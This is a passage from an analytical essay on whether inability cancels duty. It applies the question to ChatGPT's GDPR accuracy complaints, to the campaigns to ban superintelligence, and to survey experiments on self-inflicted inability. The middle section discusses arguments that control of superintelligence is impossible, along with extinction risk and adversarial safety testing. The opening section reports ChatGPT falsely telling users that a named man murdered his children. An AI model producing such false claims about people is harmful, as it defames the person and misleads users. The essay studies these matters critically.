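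The taskforce's views are not binding, and TechRadar's *EU ChatGPT Taskforce* reports that they were preliminary and did not prejudge the national investigations. The taskforce's sentence on impossibility is also in some tension with the words "every reasonable step" in Article 5, since it is presumably unreasonable to demand a step that nobody can take. The two are consistent if impossibility helps determine what the duty is but does not excuse a company that falls short of it. OpenAI could then argue that perfect accuracy was never required, but not that nobody was responsible for an error it knew about.

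In May 2026, a joint Canadian investigation found that OpenAI had broken the country's privacy law in developing ChatGPT. According to Yeni Meram's *Kanada'dan ChatGPT için dikkat çeken gizlilik kararı*, the violations included collecting sensitive personal information without permission. The federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, also treated the launch as the decision that needed justification, saying that OpenAI had struggled to explain why it launched a product that did not comply with the law.

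### Narrower options

OpenAI had several options between withdrawing ChatGPT and leaving it as it was. It could make the chatbot refuse questions about private persons, answer that it does not know when the evidence for a fact is thin, or block a person's name on request. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form* describes a form for such requests, which aims to limit the damage but in the outlet's view will not solve the problem. The form only helps people who have found out what ChatGPT produces about them.

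noyb's second complaint, filed in March 2025, shows why such measures are needed and what they can do. When a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely said that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. It also gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. OpenAI later changed ChatGPT so that it searches the internet when users ask who someone is, and noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT then stopped producing the murder story about Holmen. Refusing to answer questions about private persons would also have protected him, but it would not have helped Schrems, who is well known.

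OpenAI's inability was partly temporary. In 2024 it reportedly could not correct one fact, but by March 2025 it had found a way to stop at least one much worse falsehood. According to noyb, OpenAI has still not met its duty, because the false data may remain inside the model. That matters far less to Holmen than whether his neighbours can read the story, though noyb is right that he cannot check whether the data remains.

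These errors do far less harm than a catastrophe would. A wrong birthday is a nuisance. ChatGPT's false claim that Holmen had been convicted of murder is serious, and he said he was frightened that someone might read it and believe it, but it affects one man, who can complain and get at least part of it corrected. William Fry put ChatGPT's users at around 180 million in 2024, and withdrawing it from all of them over errors that a name filter could suppress would be hard to defend. Proportionality therefore favours the narrower options, but it gives OpenAI no reason to reject all of them.

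### Complaints, fines and amendments in late 2026

Neither of noyb's complaints appears to have produced a decision by November 2026. Both ended up in Ireland because OpenAI has its EU establishment there, and under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" the authority in the country of establishment leads on cross-border cases. The Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that the first complaint was not its alone to decide. According to noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Irish Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending about nineteen months after filing. The Irish authority took the lead on the Norwegian complaint by June 2025, and noyb listed that case as pending some twenty months after filing.

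Italy's data protection authority imposed the largest penalty, fining OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine under the same rule on 18 March 2026. Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy* explains that Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, so the Italian authority should have handed the case over. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. The violations that Diritto.it lists concerned an unreported data breach, the legal basis for training, the privacy policy and age checks, not accuracy.

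Lawmakers have not relaxed the accuracy duty either. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), EU member states agreed their position on amending the GDPR on 21 October 2026. The disputed clause, Article 88bis, concerns a different duty, the need for a legal ground to process personal data. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* relays noyb's objection that AI companies would be presumed to have an overriding "legitimate interest", one of the permitted grounds. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* likewise warns that the legislature would settle in advance part of what companies now have to show case by case. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's November summary of the Council's text, mentions no change to accuracy, and neither does the summary in Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie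 and cyber reporting rules*. The text is not yet law, and negotiations start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

Regulators or lawmakers could have responded to the dispute by stopping ChatGPT from answering questions about people, by relaxing the accuracy duty, or by leaving the duty in place but unenforced. The third has happened. Italy came closest to the first when it temporarily restricted ChatGPT's data processing in March 2023, partly because of inaccurate answers. The Hamburg and British authorities have moved some way towards the second, but their guidance does not decide the Irish cases. ChatGPT still answers questions about people, and the accuracy duty remains unchanged in the GDPR, where, as with the submarine rule, a lack of enforcement does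 not cancel it.

Regulators have not enforced the accuracy duty, but they did get other changes they wanted. An article for the Cross-Border Data Forum argues that their pressure worked without a fine, since OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and age checks within weeks. OpenAI was able to make all of these changes once it had a reason to. No one openly chose to leave the accuracy duty unenforced, which happened largely because the cases moved between authorities. If the Irish authority upholds either complaint, it can still order OpenAI to change how ChatGPT handles data about people, and fine it for what it did while the complaints were pending.

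## Superintelligence and the demand for proof of safety

ChatGPT's mistakes about people do limited damage, so regulators could let OpenAI keep running the chatbot while it looked for fixes. Campaigners against superintelligence think nobody would get the chance to fix a serious mistake with it. They want evidence that it is safe before anyone builds it, and some researchers argue that such evidence can never exist.

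### What the campaigners ask for

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, launched its Statement on Superintelligence (*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want governments to prohibit its development until two conditions hold. There must be a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter put their number at over 50,000. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser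 to Donald Trump.

The Statement is a conditional requirement, because everyone can satisfy it by not building superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right if somebody can eventually meet the conditions, but if nobody ever can, the Statement amounts to a permanent ban.

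The calls made in 2026 were more urgent. In June, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a treaty to ban superintelligence worldwide, saying there was "no technical solution in sight" for controlling AI vastly smarter than people (Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*). In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the risk of extinction. He welcomed a bill to ban superintelligence that Alex Sobel, a British MP, had introduced on 8 September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported similar efforts in the United States.

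On 18 November Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, published *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026). He asks AI researchers not to build AI that rapidly improves itself until they have "clear evidence that the systems are safe", and adds that they are nowhere close.

None of these people asks for a mathematical proof, whereas the best impossibility results are about proofs and guarantees. Scientists reach consensus on much less than proof, as they have about the safety of many vaccines, and "clear evidence" ordinarily means less than proof too. Bengio comes closest to demanding certainty, since he wants researchers to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people".

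### Yampolskiy's argument that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues at length that nobody can control superintelligence. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on two meanings of "impossible". People sometimes mean that there is a mathematical proof of impossibility from stated axioms, and sometimes only "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for a mathematical proof. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself, though he grants that engineers can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses.

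One of the proofs he reviews really is mathematical. It comes from Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues and goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could tell, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, harms people.
3. Harm could now tell whether T finishes on I, because the new program does harm exactly when T finishes.
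4. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell this for every T and every I. (This is the halting problem.)
5. So Harm cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but it shows only that no single method works for *every* program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are pessimists about AI safety, point out that the same reasoning applies to calculators. No method can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves like a calculator, yet engineers make reliable calculators. A developer needs evidence about one system, and can design that system to be easy to check.

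Later authors have tried to close this gap. In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The preprint accepts that someone could verify a fixed system at one moment. It concludes that lasting certification is available only for systems that have stopped changing, which it classes as narrow rather than general. But the Statement defines superintelligence by performance. A system that outperformed everyone at most cognitive tasks would count even if it never modified itself, and this result does not rule out verifying such a system.

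In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims much more, including a proof that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, which means roughly that a system picked at random would almost never be safe. But developers do not pick systems at random, and members of a set with measure zero can be easy to find, as whole numbers are among the real numbers.

Yampolskiy also offers a proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, the person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This argument rules out predicting every decision, but it does not rule out predicting that the decisions will stay within certain limits, just as a weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will beat them without predicting any of the moves. Yampolskiy accepts that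 statistical prediction remains possible.

Yampolskiy also argues that control and safety conflict. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under strict human control stops in the middle of the highway, while a car that decides for itself what is best drives the passenger to the gym. People who stay in control can give foolish or malicious orders, but they lose control if the machine decides. This is his most relevant argument, because the Statement asks for both safety and control. But it assumes that control means obeying any order from anyone. The signatories more plausibly mean that people can correct the system or switch it off, and a car that waits for a safe place to stop is still under its passenger's control in that sense.

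In a podcast interview, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the interview premise by premise. In this reconstruction, permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, nobody has achieved anything like this, and an extinction risk leaves no second chance. The comparison is weak, because well-established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion machines and no known law rules out well-behaved software. The record of software bugs is much better evidence, and it makes a guarantee of perfection look hopeless. But most bugs are harmless, and the record does not show whether engineers could keep the others from causing a catastrophe.

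There is strong support for the claim that nobody can guarantee the safety of an arbitrary system under all conditions. Großmann (2026) agrees in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, but adds that these worst-case results do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. There is much weaker support for the claim that nobody could ever gather good evidence about any superintelligence. Yampolskiy himself concedes that nobody currently knows the status of the control problem "with any degree of confidence".

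### The prediction argument

Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum locate the impossibility in the nature of intelligence. In an essay for a competition on AI risk they argue that knowing whether a system is safe requires predicting whether its actions will lead to acceptable outcomes. They call any method for this a safety-prediction algorithm, and they argue that none can exist for a highly intelligent system:

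1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty. To know what it will decide, it has to go through the reasons.
2. If there were a safety-prediction algorithm for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could run the algorithm on itself and predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that bears on its safety.
3. So there is no such algorithm.

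Premise 2 depends on the algorithm being simpler than the system, since otherwise the system might be unable to run it. The authors also worry that an algorithm more complex than the system might itself be a general intelligence, which would need checking too. They offer no argument from first principles for premise 1 and rely on its plausibility.

Premise 1 is plausible for the exact result of a deliberation, but the argument requires it to hold for any feature of the result. If a chess program can choose only legal moves, a trivial algorithm can predict with certainty, before the program starts calculating, that its move will be legal, although nobody yet knows which move it will make. If "harmless" were as easy to define as "legal", the same might hold for a superintelligence. "Harmless" is far harder to define, and a system that acts in the open world can do damage in many more ways,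 but the difficulty is in specifying harm, not in deliberation.

The authors say their argument rules out only *provably* safe AI. It does not cover predictions that a system is safe with high probability, since people make such predictions about themselves all the time, as when one of the authors is fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner. They still doubt that probabilities will help, because they think the stakes require proven error margins, which nobody knows how to produce for such systems. They also cite the "good regulator" theorem, on which a controller must be a model of what it controls, and infer that a controller for a superintelligence would be about as complex and dangerous as the superintelligence itself. That inference seems too quick, since a thermostat controls a house's temperature while representing almost nothing about the house.

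They claim impossibility in principle, based on an intuitive premise that they admit could be mistaken. They also say that whoever wants to deploy the system bears the burden of proof, which is correct under a conditional requirement. The weakness of these arguments therefore matters less to the campaigners than one might expect, because the case for not building yet needs only the absence of adequate evidence. A developer who relies on Yampolskiy to argue that the requirement has lapsed has to establish the harder claim that such evidence cannot be obtained.

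### Three responses to impossibility

Suppose, though, that the pessimists are right and nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe. They do not agree on what to do.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that if their argument holds up, it gives a decisive reason not to deploy any system likely to amount to general intelligence, and AI safety research should turn to preventing such systems from being built. That would require distinguishing dangerous research from harmless research and suppressing the dangerous kind. They note that governments have greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons through political will.

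Others would replace proof with risk management. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in all scenarios. Some of Haider's reasons for calling this impossible are odd. For example, no system can obey the order "Disobey this order", but no employee can either, and employers can still supervise their staff. Haider concludes that developers should accept "a small but non-zero error rate" and put their resources into detecting and correcting deviations, with human oversight. Großmann similarly treats safety as continuing risk control and warns that waiting for a solution may delay measures that are already needed.

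The third response is to make systems incrementally safer. Yampolskiy writes that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", but that it will not be safe enough where human extinction is at stake. He therefore recommends making AI safer but does not accept that this justifies building systems that carry that risk.

"Ought implies can" excludes none of these three responses, because developers can refrain, manage risks and improve their methods. It excludes only the duty to produce the proof. Let b stand for "the company builds a superintelligence", p for "it has proof that the system is safe" and m for "it keeps the risk low". The campaigners' requirement, in its strictest form, is O(b → p), and risk management replaces it with O(b → m). A company that has proof of safety has also kept the risk low, so any company that obeys the strict rule obeys the lenient one. But the lenient rule also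 permits a company to build with a low risk and no proof, which the strict rule forbids. The impossibility of p cannot justify this change while the company can refrain from building, as in the three-option example.

The responses also conflict less than they seem to. A government can prohibit superintelligence while paying for research that makes weaker systems safer. Haider's advice about error rates is explicitly for the case in which superintelligence arrives. Read that way, it describes a fallback duty, which is what an agent ought to do given that it is going to breach a first duty. For example, a driver who is going to speed ought to wear a seat belt, but this doesn't make speeding permissible.

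### The alleged duty to build

The impossibility of proving safety could help the developer's case if not building were also wrong. People who think that not building is wrong usually argue that delay will lead to deaths. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, argues that the warnings become much more plausible with "save humanity" in place of "destroy humanity". People could use AI to design a deadly virus, but they could also use it to develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even a universal one. Advanced AI might also help against asteroid strikes, runaway climate change or the collapse of food supplies, and a ban could deprive humanity of the tools it needs.

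The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most careful version of this argument. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something and a superintelligence might cure ageing. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. In his simplest comparison, they have on average about 40 years left without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, if nobody's risk of death rose above that of a healthy young adult. On these figures, building it increases their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

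That figure compares building with *never* building. The Statement asks people to wait, so the better comparison is between building now and building later. Let p now stand for the chance of catastrophe if someone builds today, q for the chance if they build after a delay, and d for the share of people who die in the meantime. Among people alive today, waiting saves more if

(1 − q)(1 − d) > 1 − p.

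About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so d is roughly 0.75 per cent for a delay of one year. If the risk p is 20 per cent, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 19.4 per cent, and a ten-year delay if it brings the risk below about 13.7 per cent. The calculation favours building, because it assumes that superintelligence would end all deaths at once and ignores future generations, whom a catastrophe would prevent from existing and a delay would not.

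So the duty to build quickly depends on how fast safety improves, and the impossibility of proof has little bearing on that. If research could not reduce the risk at all, q would equal p and waiting would only lead to more deaths. But Yampolskiy and Haider both think people can make AI safer without making it perfectly safe. Bostrom is also more cautious than one would expect from the 97 per cent. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, and he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He still disagrees with the campaigners, who want the pause before development.

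A second argument for a duty to build is that a pause could become permanent, and humanity would then lose everything superintelligence might have brought. Katja Grace, a researcher who has argued for slowing AI down, replies that a government that stops development can allow it again, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. Ralston similarly warns that people who lose control may never recover it.

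This is a good reply, with two limits. A pause is reversible for humanity but not for the people who die during it. And the value of waiting comes mostly from what people can learn meanwhile. A campaigner who believes that nobody can ever show superintelligence to be safe cannot also reassure people that the pause will end once somebody has shown it. On that view, the condition for ending the prohibition can never be met, so governments could end it only by choosing a different standard. They could do that, and bans tend to erode anyway. Miotti himself expects that within a few years the computing resources needed for superintelligence may become too small for anyone to monitor.

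If both duties are real and assurance is impossible, one of them has to give way, as the first section showed. Suppose it is the safety requirement. The developer may then build, but the justification is almost entirely the lives at stake, not the impossibility of assurance. If a proof of safety were possible but would take fifty years, the people who would die in those years would provide almost the same argument for building now. Since the argument barely changes when proof is possible, it is not an argument from "ought implies can".

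The duty to build may also be too weak to override the demand for proof of safety. The vaccine example shows at most that people should build AI that develops vaccines. Ralston mentions AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a specialised model of the kind that can save lives without general superintelligence, and Miotti's draft bill for the US Congress would restrict superintelligence but leave other AI development alone. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone can draw a clean line between dangerous and harmless research, and if they are right, a ban would do more harm than Ralston thinks.

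Bostrom's comparison with surgery also raises the question of consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably help. Similarly, a duty to save lives does not obviously include a right to risk the lives of people who have refused. Developing superintelligence would affect everyone, and the Statement's second condition, public buy-in, is the closest equivalent to a patient's consent. In a poll by the institute, an interested party, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

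### Impossible and too strict

People often call a standard impossible when their real complaint is that it is too strict. The two complaints need different evidence and lead to different results. A direct requirement that is impossible to meet lapses and leaves nothing in its place, but a requirement that is too strict should be replaced with a better one. The critic then has to propose the replacement and explain how much risk it would allow, what people would gain, and why those who bear the risk should accept it.

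The critics have a case against the strictest standards. A one in a million chance of extinction is much better than an even chance, although Yampolskiy writes that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". A demand for zero risk would be hard to defend for any technology, and not building superintelligence also has risks if it could have prevented some other disaster.

It is harder to settle how much risk is tolerable, and Haider's "small but non-zero" gives no figure. Risk analysts sometimes use a curve that relates the frequency F of an accident to the number N of people it kills. Yao states the usual rule as F × N^α ≤ k, where k is a constant and α is at least 1. With α = 1, an accident that could kill eight billion people has to be eight million times rarer than one that could kill a thousand. Großmann adds that scale matters, since a system that fails once in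 ten million uses will fail a hundred times a day if people use it a billion times a day. That may be acceptable when a failure means a chatbot gets a birthday wrong, but whether it is acceptable for a superintelligence depends on how much harm a single failure can do.

A standard short of proof can still be demanding. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers treat a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests, including attempts to make the system misbehave. Under this approach, the 0.1 per cent of cases where a system fails a safety test matter more than the 99.9 per cent it passes. The Statement's "broad scientific consensus" could rest on evidence like this. If it does, a theorem showing that perfect guarantees are impossible is no objection to the Statement, and a developer who finds the Statement too demanding has to argue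 about costs and risks.

### Not yet possible, and the duty to keep trying

Miotti's phrase "no technical solution in sight" describes Yudkowsky's weaker kind of impossibility, in which nobody can see a way to do something. Yudkowsky, though pessimistic himself, warned against sliding from this to the stronger kind. Calling safe AI impossible in theory is a claim about every design that anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute it. People once said that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks that failing to solve alignment so far is not strong evidence that it is impossible. He adds that a proof of impossibility would be useful, because nobody wants to build an unaligned system and the proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to.

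While the question is open, "ought implies can" is compatible with a duty to keep trying, since a developer can try without a guarantee of success. The duty would lapse if everyone knew that success was impossible, because there would be nothing left to try for. What trying requires depends on where success still looks possible. The theorems are about arbitrary systems, so the sensible place to look is among systems deliberately made easier to check, for instance by keeping their code fixed or limiting what they can do. Trying also means attempting to break one's own system and being willing to publish the failures, because a company that only collects successes is not testing whether it can meet the standard.

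A developer that spends heavily on safety research, finds no adequate evidence and builds anyway has met its duty to try but has still violated the conditional requirement.

The two duties may conflict if the evidence can come only from building the system. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggests something like this in the title of his essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. Researchers can study weaker systems first, but the results may not carry over to much stronger ones. If no amount of work on weaker systems could produce adequate evidence, the assurance standard could not be met even for a superintelligence that would in fact have been safe. Forgoing such a system would be a real loss, but the requirement would still bind developers unless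 somebody showed that the expected benefits justified building without the evidence.

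## A missed lunch and a fishing licence: inability that the agent caused

If nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, that is not the fault of any particular developer. But a developer may be unable to finish its safety tests before release because it assigned nearly all its engineers to other work. Self-inflicted inability, which results from the agent's own earlier choices, raises a familiar objection to "ought implies can". If inability cancels a duty, people can apparently escape their duties by making themselves unable to perform them.

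### Adams goes to the cinema

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong made this objection in a 1984 article. In his example, Adams has promised to meet Brown at 6:00, but at 5:00 he goes to a film at a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place. Once the film starts, Adams cannot reach Brown in time, so the principle implies that he no longer has a duty to meet him.

This seems odd, because the promise was meant to stop Adams from doing things like going to the cinema at 5:00, and on this account going to the cinema frees him from his duty. Brown, still waiting at 6:00, would naturally complain that Adams ought to be there, and it would be strange to reply that the duty had ended an hour before. Southwood, in *“The Thing To Do” Implies “Can”*, gives a nastier example, in which a man borrows a friend's first edition of Newton's *Principia Mathematica* and burns it. If inability cancels duty,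 he no longer has to give it back.

Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that "ought" does not entail "can" but only conversationally implies it, a notion that comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. If someone tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage around the corner, the driver will gather that it is open, because otherwise the remark would be no help. But the speaker could add "unfortunately it's closed" without contradiction, so the remark itself doesn't mean that the garage is open. Sinnott-Armstrong thought "ought" works the same way in advice. Telling Adams that he ought to meet Brown suggests that he can, since advice to do the impossible is useless. A speaker can still cancel the suggestion by telling Adams that he ought to meet Brown but, since he can't, he ought to call him. When people use "ought" to blame someone, it doesn't suggest that the person can do the thing.

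Alex King argues in *'Ought Implies Can': Not So Pragmatic After All* that this explanation is too weak. If someone tells you to save a drowning child and you reply that the child is fifty miles away, the advice looks false, not just unhelpful. Conversational suggestions also do not support inferences in reverse. Nobody who learns that a garage is closed infers that there is no garage. Yet people mostly use the principle in reverse, inferring from "she can't" that she has no duty.

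In King's best example, a teacher thinks to herself that a silent student really ought to speak up more, then discovers that he is mute. She is mortified and gives up the thought because it was false, although she had never said it to anyone. King has argued elsewhere against "ought implies can", so the example is not an attempt to rescue the principle.

Southwood makes a related complaint, using the case of a cricketer who promises to open the bowling but breaks both legs the day before the match. The cricketer plainly has no duty to bowl, but Sinnott-Armstrong's account does not let us infer this from his injury. So a theory that is right about Adams may be wrong about the cricketer. The obvious difference between the two cases is that Adams is to blame for his inability.

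### What people say about Adams

Sinnott-Armstrong was later part of a team that put the question to ordinary speakers. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) describes three of the team's experiments, which use a lunch instead of a film. Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, and the drive takes thirty minutes. In the high-blame story, he decides he does not want to have lunch with Brown and stays at home until 11:45. In the low-blame story, he leaves at 11:30, but his car unexpectedly breaks down fifteen minutes later.

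Participants read both stories in random order and rated, on a scale from −50 to 50, whether it was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. When the car had broken down, 68 per cent denied it, but when Adams had stayed at home, 60 per cent agreed. He is equally unable to get there in both stories, so his inability cannot explain the difference.

In the second experiment, participants read similar low-blame stories and answered separate questions about what the agent ought to do, what he could do and how much he was to blame. Their "ought" answers did not correlate significantly with their "can" answers, but did correlate with their blame answers. The third experiment varied whether the agent was to blame and whether he had made a promise or only expressed a wish. Participants only judged that he ought to do what he could not do when he was to blame and had a moral obligation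 in the first place.

Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, got a more extreme result across eight experiments. In the first, a man called Walter promises to pick up a friend at the airport and then becomes physically unable to do it. Participants chose among four statements, covering every combination of whether he was obligated and whether he was able. Eighty per cent chose the statement that he was obligated but unable. The pattern held when they varied the type of inability, how long it lasted and how much it covered.

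These two sets of results do not fit together well. Walter is no more to blame than the Adams whose car breaks down, but most people judged that Walter still had his duty, while most judged that Adams did not. The difference may come from the wording. The Adams question specified a time, 11:45, and asked what he "ought" to do. In the Walter question, people may have taken "obligated" to mean only that he had made a promise, which was still true. Henne and colleagues report no sample sizes. Even in the high-blame story, two people in five did not agree that Adams still ought to go.

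John Turri then tried to separate using "ought" to describe an obligation from using it to encourage someone to act. In *How "Ought" Exceeds but Implies "Can"*, he gave 120 people a story about Alex, who has promised to deliver a package by 4pm. His sister tells him he ought to do it. Depending on the version, the story left Alex's ability unmentioned, made delivery just barely possible or made it impossible. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether she was describing a moral obligation and whether she was encouraging him to go. The description ratings stayed close to 5 in all three versions. The encouragement ratings fell from 6.4 with ability unmentioned to 5.8 when delivery was just possible and 4.3 when it was impossible.

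In a second experiment, 118 people drew bars on a timeline from 1pm to 5pm. Alex had to set off by 3pm to deliver a document by 4pm. On average, people drew his ability as lasting until about 3:16 and the usefulness of encouraging him until about 3:17, but his responsibility until about 4:09. When he could email the document up to the last minute, all three ended at around 4pm. A third experiment, with 202 people, varied the tense of the "ought" statement and whom it was addressed to. People took it as describing a responsibility in every version. They took it as encouragement only when the sister spoke to Alex in the present tense, and as blame only when she spoke to him in the past tense.

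Turri concludes that people's responsibilities can exceed their abilities, but that there is no point in encouraging people to do what they can't. He suggests that philosophers may disagree about the principle because some are thinking about describing responsibilities and others about encouraging people to meet them. This diagnosis is plausible, but all his stories are about promises, and he admits that the duties of parents or political leaders may work differently.

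### How much the surveys prove

Henne and colleagues argue against the claim that "ought implies can" is true because of what the words mean. Competent speakers who know that Pat is not male will deny that Pat is a bachelor, because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. Likewise, if the meaning of "ought" included "can", competent speakers who know that Adams can't get there should deny that he ought to, but many don't. One participant wrote that Adams "won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to".

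This is evidence against the claim about meaning that Vranas and others have made. The usual worry is that participants had different times in mind, and might have meant that Adams had a duty at 11:00 and was unable to fulfil it at 11:45, which is compatible with the principle. Turri's timelines address this worry fairly well, because people drew the responsibility as continuing after the ability had gone. But when other researchers offered participants answers tied to particular times, the responses fitted the principle. The evidence is mixed, and the results seem to depend a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

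Henne and colleagues go too far when they add that if the principle is not true because of what its words mean, it is hard to see why it would be true at all. "People should not be punished for crimes they did not commit" is true, but not because of what "punish" means. A philosopher can argue, as a moral claim, that it would be unreasonable or pointless to require the impossible of anyone. A survey could show that many people disagree with that claim, but not that they are right.

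The surveys help show how the principle might have come to seem obvious. Henne and colleagues suggest that philosophers assume that nobody is to blame for failing to do what they cannot do, and that people ought to do something only if they would be to blame for not doing it. "Ought implies can" follows from these two assumptions. The first fails for Adams. By 11:45 he could no longer get to the lunch on time, but most of us would still blame him for missing it. That blame is fair, because he controlled whether he left in time.

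### Arguments that inability ends a duty

The philosopher Bart Streumer has argued directly for the principle, and for the stronger claim that nobody has a *reason* to do what they cannot do. His first argument starts from absurd examples. Jane, an ordinary person, has no reason to travel back in time and prevent slavery, or to reach the other side of the world within thirty seconds to stop a plane crash. One could explain each example with a special rule, such as "there are no reasons to travel in time", but the list of rules would never end. It is simpler to suppose that nobody has a reason to do the impossible.

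His second argument is that tables and chairs have no reasons to act because they cannot act, and a person who cannot do a certain thing is in the same position as a chair with respect to that thing. His third argument, about deliberation, is that if there were reasons to do the impossible, the reasons to prevent past atrocities would outweigh almost everything else, and a rational person would spend their days trying to travel back in time.

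Henne, Semler and colleagues (2019), in *Against Some Recent Arguments for ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, reject all three. They hold that if Jane travelled back and stopped slavery, she would have a reason to do so, and therefore she already has that reason. I think Streumer is right to answer that the example shows only that she would have a reason if she were able. The skeptics' reply about furniture is better. Chairs lack rationality and intentions, which is enough to explain why nothing is required of them. Streumer answers with a person who is irreversibly paralysed but still rational, and asks why rationality alone should give her reasons to do things she can never do.

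None of these examples is much like Adams. Jane never could prevent slavery, whereas Adams could have met Brown if he had left on time. So defenders of the principle also need an account of what happens when an ability disappears, and they get one by attaching times to duties. Let m stand for "Adams meets Brown at noon" and l for "Adams leaves by 11:30". Their view is then:

1. At 11:00, ◇m is true, and because of his promise so is O m.
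2. Meeting Brown at noon requires leaving by 11:30, so at 11:00 he also ought to leave by then (O l).
3. At 11:31 he is still at home. Now m is impossible, so O m lapses.
4. But he has already breached the duty to leave by 11:30, which he was perfectly able to fulfil.

In cases like this, the duty lapses only because the agent has already done something wrong. On Streumer's view, it is still true afterwards that Adams ought to *have* met Brown and ought not to have made himself unable to, and that he is to blame. The lapse therefore doesn't excuse Adams in any way that matters to Brown.

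Vranas's version of the principle requires the agent to have both the ability and the opportunity at the time of the obligation. *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can* (Vranas 2024) gives a good example of a self-inflicted inability with duties before and after it. An official who controls the only dose of an antidote asks two parents for bribes, then takes a drug that leaves him unconscious for an hour. While he is unconscious, it is not obligatory for him that the parents do not pay. It was obligatory for him before he took the drug, and when he wakes up he will have to return any bribes they paid.

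Streumer also asks when Adams's duty ends, if not at 11:30, since presumably it does not go on for ever. The natural answer is noon, because after noon Adams could keep the appointment only by changing the past. But that is already true after 11:30, since he would have to have left earlier. The argument is ingenious, but I doubt that it persuades anyone who finds the original case compelling. A promise to meet at noon ends at noon, which is when Adams's failure is complete. Turri's participants, who drew the responsibility as ending around the deadline, seem to have thought of it this way.

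Andrew Bassford defends the compromise that "ought" implies "can *or could have*". On this view, Adams still has a duty but the mute student does not. Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, objects that this does not cover every example, because people also think that incompetent teachers ought to explain things clearly, even teachers who never could.

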